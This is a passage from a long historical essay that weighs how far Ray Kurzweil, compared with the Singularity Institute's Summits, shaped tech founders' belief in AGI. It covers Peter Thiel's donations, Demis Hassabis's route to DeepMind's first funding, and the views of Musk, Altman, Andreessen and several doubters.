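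Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both taught that AGI is possible and matters more than other technologies, so a founder who believes only those two things could have learned them from either man. A founder who also talks of merging with machines has probably listened to Kurzweil, while one who fears that no other superintelligence will follow the first has probably listened to Yudkowsky.

### The case that they are one movement

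Critics have argued that the hopeful and the worried never really separated. In their article on the "TESCREAL" bundle, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) treat enthusiasm for AGI and fear of it as products of the same ideology, which promises utopia if people build AGI correctly. In *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker (2025) discusses Kurzweil and Yudkowsky alongside Silicon Valley's plans to colonize space. He finds in all of them a faith that technology will solve every problem, that growth can continue forever and that people can escape any limit, including death.

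Much evidence suggests that the hopeful and the fearful share an outlook. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if companies built it now, say that they both still "dream of wonderful transhumanist futures", and Yudkowsky admits to several years as an "accelerationist". They recommend that people who hope AI will save them from dying have their brains preserved instead, as the Extropians were advising in the early 1990s. They object to the speed and method of AI development, but would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds.

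Two doctrines can share origins without being equivalent, though. Joy agreed with a paragraph by Kaczynski, whose bomb had maimed a friend of Joy's, and nobody would put the two men in one movement. Kurzweil wants AI development to continue, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and each would consider the other's preferred law a disaster. Gebru and Torres are right that both camps told rich people that AGI would be the most important technology in history. For premise 4, this matters more than whether the doctrines are equivalent, because an investor who heard the warnings might remember how powerful the machine would be and forget the danger.

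In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found the same pattern in both: a feeling of not belonging in the present world, the hope of a new and perfect one, and the promise of purified bodies to live in it. The pattern fits Kurzweil well, since he expects to live without ageing, hopes to bring back his dead father and has predicted the year of the singularity.

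Yudkowsky had already complained in 2007 about people who dismiss the subject as "geek religion" without learning any of the arguments, and when *Scientific American* asked whether he was religious, he said no. He had a point, because the resemblance to religion cannot settle whether AGI will arrive in 2029, which depends on computers and algorithms. But the resemblance is a reason to give less weight to the number of believers. If people who long to escape death would accept a forecast of AGI whether or not the evidence was good, their acceptance is poor evidence that it is true. Kurzweil's choice of 2045, when he would be 97, deserves the same caution.

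The comparison with religion suits the young Yudkowsky better than the older one. At 18 he was ready to die, and to let everyone else die, for something greater than humanity. He later compared the change he should have made in 2001 to an adult believer noticing for the first time that God does not exist. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's later outlook "deep atheism", a basic mistrust of nature and of intelligence by itself. One of Yudkowsky's favourite examples is of biologists who hoped that predators would evolve to have fewer young for the good of the group. When researchers bred insects for small populations, the insects evolved to eat one another's young.

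## The Singularity Summits and the institute behind them

The Singularity Institute ran the Singularity Summits, and Kurzweil was the main attraction. By 2007 he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve and whether it would turn out well, but both continued to take part in the Summits until 2012. The institute's role counts against premise 4, which holds that technology founders and investors met Kurzweil's case for AGI without help from an AI-risk organization, especially since DeepMind found its first investor through the 2010 Summit.

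### Stanford, May 2006

The first Summit was held on 13 May 2006 in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium, with free entry. A month earlier, in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to a mailing list and told readers to book quickly. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about people and computers, hosted the event. The co-sponsors included the institute, Kurzweil's website, a student transhumanist group and Clarium Capital, the hedge fund of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Thiel moderated with Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director.

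Kurzweil gave the keynote speech. In the press release, he repeated his forecast that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029. He was asked to address whether the singularity would come gradually or suddenly and how people would stay in control, questions that concerned the institute as much as him. Nick Bostrom spoke about AI and existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), and Yudkowsky spoke about the intelligence explosion.

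Several speakers were not believers. Douglas Hofstadter, who had organized the 2000 Stanford debate, still had doubts. Sebastian Thrun, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, said little about the singularity and mostly described Stanley, the robot car his team had used to win a desert race the year before. The environmental writer Bill McKibben appeared from Maine as a life-size 3D image and objected to people who want to live forever.

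*Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, quotes Kurzweil's publicist, who counted more than 1,800 filled seats and another 1,000 people on the waiting list. She credited Emerson with leading the effort "in conjunction with Kurzweil". A publicist has reason to overstate attendance, but even half that number would have been a large crowd for the subject. The audience included skeptics, though. Another attendee in the roundup noticed that the loudest applause went to the speakers most hostile to technological change.

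*Is the singularity near?* (2006), a post on the blog Science and Reason, suggested that Kurzweil might be the most rigorous speaker on the subject apart from Thrun, but found little science in his ideas. The blogger was most impressed by Hofstadter's point that the topic needed more rigorous discussion. A free event near Silicon Valley attracts many curious people, and nobody is known to have traced a belief in AGI to this summit.

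The institute did not yet appear to be focused on the dangers of AI. In the comments on an earlier post, Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a reader called Kip wrote that the institute's members seemed both enthusiastic and optimistic. A supporter protested that everyone there was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Kip then quoted the institute's website, where its stated mission was to "accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Someone replying for the institute admitted that parts of the site were four or five years out of date. A founder who read the site in 2006 could easily have mistaken the institute for another branch of Kurzweil's movement.

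### Seven years of talks

The Summit stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2008 and then alternated between New York and the Bay Area. It soon began charging admission. Myers reported in the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence* (2009) that a weekend ticket for the fourth Summit, held in 2009 at the 92nd Street Y in New York, cost $498. More than 800 people came, which was typical of the later Summits.

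MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the talks for all seven years. The table below groups them by subject, based on their titles, and leaves out introductions, panels, debates, interviews and question sessions. The first count covers talks on the dangers of advanced AI or the singularity and how to avoid them, plus one talk on giant risks in general. The second covers other talks on the singularity, on machines with general or superhuman intelligence, and on copying the brain.

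| Year | Place | AI risk | AGI or the singularity | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2007 | Bay Area | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| 2008 | Bay Area | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 2009 | New York | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 2010 | San Francisco | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| 2011 | New York | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| 2012 | Bay Area | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | | 10 | 46 | 71 |

Sorting the talks by title is rough, and someone else would classify a few of them differently. For example, Stephen Omohundro's 2007 talk on self-improving AI counts here as a talk on AGI, although the institute worried most about self-improvement. The list of talks seems reliable. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, a LessWrong index that ends in 2011, omits only three of these talks, none of them on AI risk.

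Talks on AI risk would remain a small minority even if several titles were reclassified. They made up 8% of the total, and half of them came in the first two years. Someone who attended in 2008 could have heard Peter Diamandis on the X Prize, Esther Dyson on personal genomics and Kurzweil on exponential progress without hearing a talk on the dangers of AI. Kurzweil was on the program in all seven years, and Yudkowsky, who had founded the institute, in five.

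Audiences seem to have preferred Kurzweil too. In 2009 he walked on to what Myers called "wild applause". According to The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, Yudkowsky said at a panel the next day that once he realized there was a problem, it had never occurred to him not to save the world. He got only scattered laughter and clapping, though the journal's reporter disliked his manner and may have noticed the silence more than the applause.

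Whether premise 4 fails for people who came to believe in AGI at a Summit depends on what counts as help. The institute booked the hall, chose the speakers and sold the tickets, so without it these people would not have heard Kurzweil there. But most of what they heard was not the institute's argument. An investor convinced by Kurzweil's talk in 2008 was persuaded by Kurzweil at an event run by an AI-risk organization. Premise 4 as stated excludes this investor, which gives Kurzweil a little too little credit.

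Over lunch in 2009, two hedge-fund managers told Myers they had flown in from London for the Summit because the singularity was vital to their long-term investments. They therefore already believed in its importance before they attended. But Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who did not attend, told her that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity.

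### Kurzweil on the institute's board

Kurzweil's formal tie to the institute was weaker than his place on the summit program suggests. Joshua Fox, a supporter of the institute, wrote in *The Singularity Wars* that Kurzweil served on its board "in varying capacities" until 2010. When readers questioned this, Fox said he had taken the dates 2007 to 2010 from Wikipedia and vaguely remembered seeing Kurzweil's name on the list of directors.

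A commenter who had looked through the minutes gave a stranger account, in which Kurzweil and Emerson had a misunderstanding and Kurzweil did not know for most of his time on the board that he was a director. He had attended one meeting at most. The commenter had not been at the institute in those years and was relying on its records, but someone inventing a story would be unlikely to choose one that made the institute look so careless. Kurzweil was therefore a director on paper from about 2007 to 2010, but probably had almost no part in running the institute. His directorship is poor evidence that he shared the institute's worries or took direction from it on what he told the public.

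### What drew Peter Thiel

Thiel helped to pay for the conference where Kurzweil spoke, donated to the institute that warned about AI, and made the first large investment in DeepMind. If Thiel owed his belief in AGI to Kurzweil alone, some credit for that investment could go to the movement.

The earliest testimony suggests that Yudkowsky's work helped draw Thiel to the institute. In April 2006 the blog Fight Aging! praised Emerson for acquiring Thiel as an adviser and patron. Emerson wrote to correct this, saying that Thiel had become involved partly because he was impressed by the institute's vision and objectives, "and especially by Yudkowsky's work". Emerson was raising money for the institute and had reason to advertise that a famous investor admired its chief thinker. But he wrote within months of Thiel's first known gift and was turning down credit the blog had given him, so he is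 probably right about why Thiel chose the institute. He did not say where Thiel had first heard that AGI was possible.

Thiel's own account is vaguer. On the 2009 panel, with Yudkowsky beside him, he said he had known when he was young that he wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he found out about the singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world". He did not name Kurzweil or Yudkowsky as his source. It is also hard to tell from the dates which of them it was. Thiel began funding the institute in 2005, according to *The Optimist*, a book on Sam Altman and OpenAI quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. *The Singularity Is Near* came out the same year, and Kurzweil's earlier book had come out in 1999.

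Thiel's reasons for caring about AGI differ from both men's. In his 2009 talk he called the singularity the most important economic, political and technological question. He argued that credit is a claim on the future, since a bank lends only if it expects the borrower to have more money later, and that a severe credit crisis therefore means people were wrong about future growth. He blamed the crisis of the time on the slow progress of technology. Hodson's magazine investigation, *DeepMind and Google*, reports that Thiel told the same Summit that his biggest fear was the singularity taking too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising.

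Thiel's fear fits badly with Kurzweil's theory. If information technology improves along a smooth exponential curve whatever any one person does, there is little reason to worry about delay, and progress should have sped up in recent years, but Thiel thought it had slowed down. His fear also fits badly with the institute's view that AGI might come before anybody knew how to make it safe. He might have learned from Kurzweil or the institute that AGI was possible and important, but he seems to have had his own reasons for wanting it soon.

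Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* records that in February 2006 Thiel offered $100,000 to match other people's donations to the institute, and that in May 2007 he supplied half of another $400,000 in matching funds. He also joined the institute's advisory board. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists the Thiel Foundation's total as $1,627,000, so about $1.3 million came in other gifts.

Premise 5 therefore holds for Thiel, but premise 4 fails, at least for his giving. The institute attracted the money and spent it. Kurzweil may have supplied the belief that came before the gifts, but nobody, including Thiel, is known to have said so.

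### Hassabis and the 2010 Summit

Demis Hassabis wanted to raise money for an AGI company, and by 2010 he had heard that California had investors who might fund one. Hodson reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Summit so that he could get one minute with Thiel. Hassabis refused to be interviewed for Hodson's article, and most of its 25 sources were anonymous. But Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for his history of DeepMind, also says that Hassabis went to the Summit to find an investor.

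The institute knew the work of Shane Legg, the co-founder whose forecast of AGI went back to Kurzweil's 1999 book. Legg spoke at the same Summit about how to measure intelligence in any kind of machine. According to *Book review*, an account of Mallaby's history, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

Hassabis gave his talk one afternoon in August, in a hall on the edge of San Francisco Bay. He was 34 and visibly nervous, and he paused before the term "AGI" when he said he would discuss different approaches to building it. He said researchers had tried two approaches. Some had written rules for a machine to think with, but the results had disappointed everyone because the mind was too subtle to describe that way. Others were trying to copy the brain's physical networks, which he compared to mapping every star in the universe. He thought they were also looking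 at the wrong level, like someone examining a computer's transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works.

He proposed a middle course, in which AI researchers would learn from the methods the brain uses to handle information but ignore most of its wiring. Brain scanners had recently made this practical by letting scientists observe people's brains during a task. His example was sleep, when the brain replays the day's experiences and draws general principles from them. A program could do the same. DeepMind later used replay in the systems that taught themselves to play games.

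The opening slide carried a small blue logo with the name DeepMind, which nobody had used in public before. Hassabis did not officially found the company until 15 November. As Hodson describes it, the talk contained no exponential curves, no date for AGI and no warning, so a listener would have had trouble telling from it which side of the movement had organized the conference.

Mallaby described the meeting with Thiel at a launch event for his book, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Hassabis had only a minute with Thiel. He had been the second-best chess player in the world for his age at about 13, and he knew that Thiel had also played seriously. Instead of describing his company, he told Thiel that chess is all about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Players usually value the two equally, but a bishop can cross the board in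 one move and stays on squares of one colour, while a knight makes short jumps and can eventually reach any square. Thiel found him interesting and invited him to his house the next day to hear the pitch.

Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), following the *New York Times*, places the chess conversation at a party in Thiel's home. The accounts agree on what Hassabis said and what happened next.

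Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested about $2 million at a valuation of $4 million, which gave it half the company. Hodson puts the whole round at £2 million, with £1.4 million from Thiel and £600,000 from others. Thiel's £1.4 million was worth roughly $2.2 million at the time, so the two accounts agree on his contribution.

### Thiel's reasons for investing

Mallaby explains the investment partly by Thiel's theory of venture capital. He writes that most firms vote on investments, and that Thiel thought voting led them to companies nobody objected to. Such companies would do badly as a group, because nearly all venture capital profit comes from a few improbable successes. Thiel preferred ideas that most people rejected, and let one enthusiastic partner commit the firm to an investment. In 2010 few ideas were less popular with investors than AGI. Mallaby also reports that by late 2012 Thiel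 had come to think DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream.

An investor with this theory doesn't need to expect AGI. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the early investors made a return of 5,000%, according to Hodson, so they got back about 51 times what they had put in. If Thiel had expected exactly that from success and nothing from failure, he would have needed only a 1 in 51 chance of success, or about 2%, to break even on average. The investment alone is therefore weak evidence that he believed in AGI. His donations are better evidence, because he could not expect to profit from them.

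Not all of Thiel's partners shared his interest. Luke Nosek, who sat on DeepMind's board, flew to London for its meetings and came back sharing Hassabis's enthusiasm. The others, who hadn't attended, wanted to know what the product would be. Hassabis found the question absurd because he expected AGI to change every product. Founders Fund decided at the last minute not to lead DeepMind's third funding round, though it still invested some money. Working for the Summit's patron had evidently not been enough to convince these investors about AGI, and Nosek seems to have stayed convinced mostly because he kept seeing Hassabis.

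Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who became one of the largest donors to work on AI risk, has said that he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Many accounts mistakenly name him as a second original backer, which makes it look as if people worried about AI funded DeepMind from the beginning. The first round came mostly from Thiel, who had told a Summit audience the year before that he was more afraid of delay.

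### Whether DeepMind needed the Summit

Mallaby thinks Hassabis had "no plan B" and that no other investor was crazy enough to back an AI start-up whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. There was little funding to be had in London. When Hassabis tried to raise money there in the late 1990s for his first company, a games studio, one supposed venture capitalist gave him too much to drink at lunch and then offered him a job as a currency trader. And a founder with another offer would hardly have given up half of the company for only $2 million.

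Hassabis's behaviour supports Mallaby, since he would not have spent a year seeking an invitation if he could have telephoned Founders Fund. The conference also helped him choose a target, because a billionaire who publicly worried that the singularity was coming too slowly was a likely investor in a company like DeepMind.

Still, "nobody else" is a strong claim about people Hassabis never asked. Suppose ten other investors were rich and eccentric enough to consider it, and each had a 5% chance of saying yes. The chance that at least one would have agreed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That is probably too high, because the ten would have shared the same doubts and tended to refuse together. But other people put £600,000 into the first round, and some of them might have invested a smaller amount without Thiel. Hassabis was also very persuasive. At his games studio, a demonstration had crashed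 at the industry's biggest festival, and he still got the money.

Without the Summit, Thiel probably would not have invested in DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis might still have started the company, but later or with less money. Even a two-year delay could have mattered a lot, because Google and others were beginning to hire the same researchers.

Hassabis had wanted to build AGI since he was a teenager, and Thiel had been giving money to the cause for about five years, so the Summit only had to bring them together. DeepMind's first funding is therefore a poor example of Kurzweil's independent influence. He can claim some indirect credit through Legg's forecast and the crowds that made the Summit worth attending, but an AI-risk organization ran the conference where Hassabis wanted to speak, and its founder introduced him to Thiel.

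### The sale of the Summit and the new name

Fox never heard the Singularity Institute and Singularity University quarrel, though he joked that anyone would have expected them to fight like the rival liberation fronts in *Monty Python's Life of Brian*. Outsiders did confuse the two. Graduates of Singularity University would say they had been "at Singularity last week", the way people say "at Harvard". For months, Fox himself kept typing the wrong web address for the institute and ending up at the Self Insurance Association of Illinois.

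He thought the two bodies had almost nothing in common apart from the word "singularity". The count of talks supports his view that the Summit had always been off-topic for the institute and was closer to what the university did, because speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them.

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, along with the institute's brand and the domain singularity.org. The institute would continue under a new name and help produce the Summit in some later years. The university planned to rebuild the program around the subjects it taught, which included energy, medicine and entrepreneurship, as well as a single subject combining AI and robotics.

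Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, said that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000. He promised to change the institute's name so that nobody would confuse the two organizations again. He wanted to use the money from the sale, whose price neither side published, to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

The announcement gives two accounts of the Summit's origin. Near the top, it credits the Singularity Institute with founding the Summit in 2006, but further down it names Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders and leaves out the institute. MIRI credits all three on its own page. In 2006, Emerson had insisted that the first Summit was a Stanford event and that the institute only co-sponsored it. Each version suited whoever gave it, since a university sells more tickets with Kurzweil's name and a small charity benefits from Stanford's. Some people later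 remembered getting interested in AI at "Kurzweil's conference", which is how its owners described it too.

In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI said it had agreed to the change as part of the sale. In its market research, researchers said they might feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or partisan. The new name was deliberately bland, like a university department's, and suited an institute that was turning to technical research. Fox liked it but worried it might suggest that the institute was trying to build machine intelligence as fast as possible.

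Some of the institute's supporters were relieved that it no longer ran the conference. One commenter on Fox's essay had found it bizarre that the institute gave stage time to people who did not really agree with it, and expected to donate more now that it had stopped.

### What the two sides gained from each other

Kurzweil brought the institute an audience it could not have attracted alone. In 2006 it was a tiny charity with an out-of-date website, and he had written a bestseller. More than 1,800 people came to a Summit where he gave the keynote, and those who came for him could also hear Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Kurzweil already had readers, so he needed the Summit less than the institute did. It gave him a friendly audience every year and opponents who took him seriously enough to argue with him. In 2009 he devoted one of his two talks to his critics.

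The money is harder to add up. If all 800 people had paid the full $498 in 2009, tickets would have brought in about $400,000, but speakers and reporters don't pay, and halls in Manhattan are expensive. Thiel's $1.6 million was probably worth more to the institute than any profit from the conference, and the sale of the conference added an unknown sum. Singularity University gained a well-known event and sole use of the word "singularity", which suited a school that sold courses to executives. Thiel's firm gained the most. At a return of 5,000%, $2 million earns a profit of about $100 million, about sixty times what his foundation gave the institute.

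Fox called the Summit the institute's main means of publicity because famous scientists and inventors who appeared there gave it their "tacit endorsement". Peter Norvig of Google, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologist Steven Pinker all spoke, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman answered questions in 2012. Appearing there did not mean they accepted that AI might destroy humanity. But a founder who saw the institute's staff on the same program as Norvig would have found it harder to dismiss them as cranks or to dismiss AGI.

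The Summit seems to have done less for the institute's recruitment. The useful people mentioned by commenters on Fox's essay had come through the institute's writings on AI, and Fox came across its website in 2005, before there was a Summit. The institute thought its AI writings brought in too few such people, which is partly why Yudkowsky spent years writing about rationality.

People who wanted to build AGI moved easily between the two sides. Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* describes Ben Goertzel as the institute's director of research while he was also acting chief executive of Novamente, his own AI company. At the Summits he spoke about a positive singularity within nine years and about his open-source AGI project. An engineer who heard him in 2008 was listening to an officer of an AI-risk organization explain how to build AGI, and had no obvious way to tell whether the enthusiasm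 came from Kurzweil's movement or from the institute.

Thiel and Yudkowsky ended up on opposite sides. According to a recording obtained by the *Washington Post*, Thiel said in a lecture on 15 September 2025 that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science. "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer," he said, meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, whose work had impressed him twenty years earlier.

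## Believers who came by other routes or borrowed only the vocabulary

Demis Hassabis already wanted to build AGI when he went to the 2010 Summit to seek funding from Peter Thiel. If Kurzweil had nothing to do with that ambition, then not every founder of a leading AI company needed his influence to pursue AGI. And if people who knew his argument well remained unconvinced, knowing it was not enough to make someone a believer.

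### How Hassabis came to AI

Hassabis told The Times Magazine that his interest in AI began with chess. As a child he studied his own games, and began to wonder what intelligence is and how his brain came up with its ideas. In a 2026 conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), he didn't mention Kurzweil but said that as a teenager he read a lot of science fiction, biographies of Turing and the physicist Richard Feynman, and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and machines. He loved physics but thought it had too many big questions for one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help with all of them.

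Hassabis said he had pursued this aim for more than thirty years, so by his account he began before mid-1996, well before *The Age of Spiritual Machines* was published. His career is consistent with that, though successful people often remember their youth as leading straight to their success. He helped make *Theme Park*, a video game whose AI responded to how each person played. In the sixteen years between the game and DeepMind, according to Fast Company Middle East, he took a degree in computer science and a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. He could have come across Kurzweil's first book, published in 1990, but there is no sign that he did.

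Hassabis kept his belief when there was little to support it. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* that he told a London audience DeepMind had planned for success in 2010 although "nothing was working". The company's first system had to learn Atari games from about 20,000 screen pixels, without being told where the ball was. For months it kept losing 21–0 at Pong to the game's built-in opponent. DeepMind had raised only a couple of million dollars, which was running out, and Hassabis wondered whether he was ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning games. He had doubted his timing, but apparently not that AGI was possible or worth his career. He says he would have found some way to work on it, perhaps at a university, even if things had not worked out.

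Hassabis's date for AGI is the only one of his beliefs that might come from Kurzweil. In an interview transcribed on Versolexis, he recalled that DeepMind's founders extrapolated the progress of computing and algorithms and predicted that AGI would take about twenty years. He mentioned Shane Legg's old blog posts. Legg says he formed his own forecast after reading Kurzweil, so Hassabis may have got his date from Kurzweil through Legg. The Singularity Institute helped Hassabis find an investor, but by then he had wanted to build AGI for at least fourteen years.

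### Sutskever, Musk and Altman

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has left less evidence of where his belief came from. He studied neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and helped build the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. He probably didn't get the idea that AGI was close from Hinton, who thought Legg's forecast was crazy. But he had seen networks improve as they grew, which was reason enough to expect more from larger ones. He isn't known to have credited his belief to Kurzweil or any AI-risk organization. He and Kurzweil both worked at Google from 2013 to 2015. The clearest link between them is Smart Reply, which Kurzweil's team worked on and whose first version used a method Sutskever had helped invent.

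Elon Musk's route is better documented. He met Hassabis in 2012 and told him that a colony on Mars would be a refuge if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that AI could follow people there. Musk invested in DeepMind, and said in June 2014 that he had done it to keep an eye on AI, not to make money. That August he wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and recommended *Superintelligence*, in which Nick Bostrom argued that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. The book therefore strengthened a worry that Musk already had.

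Musk must have known about Kurzweil, whom his friend Larry Page had hired, but he is not known to have credited Kurzweil with his belief in AGI. Like Kurzweil, he is interested in merging people with machines, and in 2016 he co-founded Neuralink to connect brains to computers. But he called the device he had in mind a "neural lace", a term from Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, and he wanted it so that people could keep up with AI. Talk of merging is therefore weaker evidence of Kurzweil's influence than it may seem.

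Sam Altman has said more about the people who warned about AI than about Kurzweil. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's book and thanked Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, for reading drafts. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, the founder of the first AI-risk organization, had "got many of us interested in AGI" and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted companies like OpenAI to stop, so the remark may exaggerate, but it is still a direct statement about where Altman's interest came from.

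Altman doesn't seem to have relied on Kurzweil's date either. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman recalls discussing superintelligence with his colleagues over lunch a decade ago, when they didn't expect to live to see it. If he remembers correctly, he helped start OpenAI because he thought AGI was possible and extremely important, whether or not it would come in his lifetime. But in 2017 he wrote that it would probably happen "sooner than most people think", so either he changed his mind quickly or he now remembers himself as more doubtful than he was.

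### People who knew the argument and doubted it

Hofstadter, whose book helped draw Hassabis to AI, knew Kurzweil's case well. He put Kurzweil on his Stanford panel in 2000 and spoke at the first Summit in 2006. In 2007 he told *American Scientist* that the books of Kurzweil and Moravec mixed good ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that it was hard to tell them apart. Kurzweil's charts had been available to him for more than twenty years, but he held out until 2023, when he said in an interview that the success of deep learning had shaken his core beliefs and that AI now terrified him.

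Mitch Kapor went further and bet against Kurzweil in 2002, with $20,000 at stake for charity. Both men published their reasons, so Kapor had access to Kurzweil's own case for 2029. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, on emotions and on experience that nobody can write down, and that a long conversation would expose a machine without them. He had founded a successful software company and understood exponential improvements in hardware, but he didn't think they would give machines what they lacked.

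Paul Allen is a weaker example, because his 2011 article cited only one work by Kurzweil, an essay. But in 2014 he founded the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, so he was willing to fund AI research while rejecting Kurzweil's schedule. Investing in AI therefore does not show that an investor expected AGI soon.

These men and Scott Aaronson, who read *The Singularity Is Near* and rejected its date, are good evidence that Kurzweil's argument was not enough by itself to convince technically expert readers. Legg may have been persuaded because he already trusted exponential trends and knew a mathematical theory of general intelligence. Or the doubters may simply have disliked the conclusion. Hofstadter found the idea of machines overtaking people distressing, and that may have made him slower to accept it.

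### Altman's essays and the three schools

Two of Altman's essays contain ideas that sound like Kurzweil's but don't name him. In *The Merge*, Altman wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to discuss when humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. He said people "used to call this the singularity" but now avoided the word because it felt uncomfortably real or because it implied a single moment. He thought the merge had already begun, since phones directed what people did and social media determined how they felt.

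Hudson (2017), responding to the essay that December, thought Altman's merge was different from the traditional singularity, which Hudson understood as the point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can usefully predict the future. In his view, Altman was writing about human intelligence speeding up, and was assuming that the machines would want to bring us along. But Hudson was describing Vinge's singularity. Kurzweil's had always included merging, so Altman was closer to Kurzweil than Hudson suggested.

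Altman shared Kurzweil's hope for a merge but gave a different reason for it. Kurzweil expects people and machines to become one without a struggle, whereas Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he thought two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had stressed this danger.

He may also have borrowed a mathematical phrase without the mathematics. He wrote that hardware was improving exponentially, that the number of clever people working on AI was growing exponentially too, and that "double exponential functions get away from you fast". Multiplying two exponentials gives another ordinary exponential:

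e^(at) × e^(bt) = e^((a + b)t)

If computing power and the number of researchers each double every two years, their product doubles every year, whereas in Kurzweil's double exponential the doubling time keeps shrinking. A careful reader of his appendix would have known the difference, although anyone writing a short essay might use "double exponential" loosely.

Another remark in the essay is better evidence against Kurzweil's influence. Altman said the most surprising thing he had learned from working on OpenAI was how closely AI breakthroughs followed increases in computing power. Kurzweil had been arguing since 1999 that computing power largely determines when machines will match people, and someone convinced by that argument would have been much less surprised.

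By June 2025 Altman was using the word "singularity" again. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He described the use of AI in AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and wrote that progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve". In Yudkowsky's three schools, the event horizon belongs to Vinge, self-improvement to Good and the smooth curve to Kurzweil. Altman uses phrases from all three within a few pages, but the essay doesn't show which of them, if any, he had read.

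He based his case mostly on what OpenAI had already built. He pointed to the models GPT-4 and o3, to agents that could do useful work, and to scientists who said AI had made them two or three times as productive. If AI allowed researchers to do a decade's work in a year, he argued, progress would obviously speed up. His argument doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and he gave no date for human-level AI.

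### Naming Kurzweil as a source

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist who co-founded the web browser company Netscape, quotes Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and includes Kurzweil in a list of 56 "patron saints". The list also includes Andy Warhol, several anonymous Twitter accounts and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. Andreessen invited readers to study these people's work in place of endnotes, so the list shows whom he admired in October 2023, but not who first gave him an idea or when.

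The manifesto also lists the economist Friedrich Hayek as a saint. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, considers the manifesto a creed for a religion of progress. He notes that the choice of Hayek might seem surprising, because Hayek fiercely criticized what he called the "religion of the engineers", though Farrell's title calls him its true prophet. Naming a predecessor therefore doesn't show how much a writer agrees with him.

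Andreessen wanted people to speed up technology deliberately to "ensure the fulfillment" of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, whereas Kurzweil presents the law as a regularity that has held through wars and depressions without anyone's help. Andreessen also wrote that people will always be the masters of technology and that job growth can continue forever. He expected an "intelligence takeoff", but his economic argument would work equally well for someone who expected AI to remain a tool, and he did not mention Kurzweil's date of 2029. He clearly knew and liked Kurzweil's work, but the manifesto alone doesn't establish that he believed in human-level AI, let alone that he believed in it because of Kurzweil.

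Andreessen listed "existential risk" first among the names for what he called a demoralization campaign. He therefore did not credit the AI-risk organizations, but people seldom credit opponents, even those they have learned from.

According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Bill Gates also praised Kurzweil, once saying that nobody was better at predicting the future of AI. This is good evidence that Gates knew and respected Kurzweil's forecasts, but he could have respected them because they agreed with what he already thought.

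### The singularity statements of 2026

In 2026 several of the most powerful people in technology said that the singularity had begun or was close. Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity" (Kahn, *Welcome to the singularity*, 2026). That month Hassabis called the claim "very premature" in a Bloomberg interview at Davos (summarized in Stellar Moments, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age*, 2026). Four months later he ended Google's developer conference by saying humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity".

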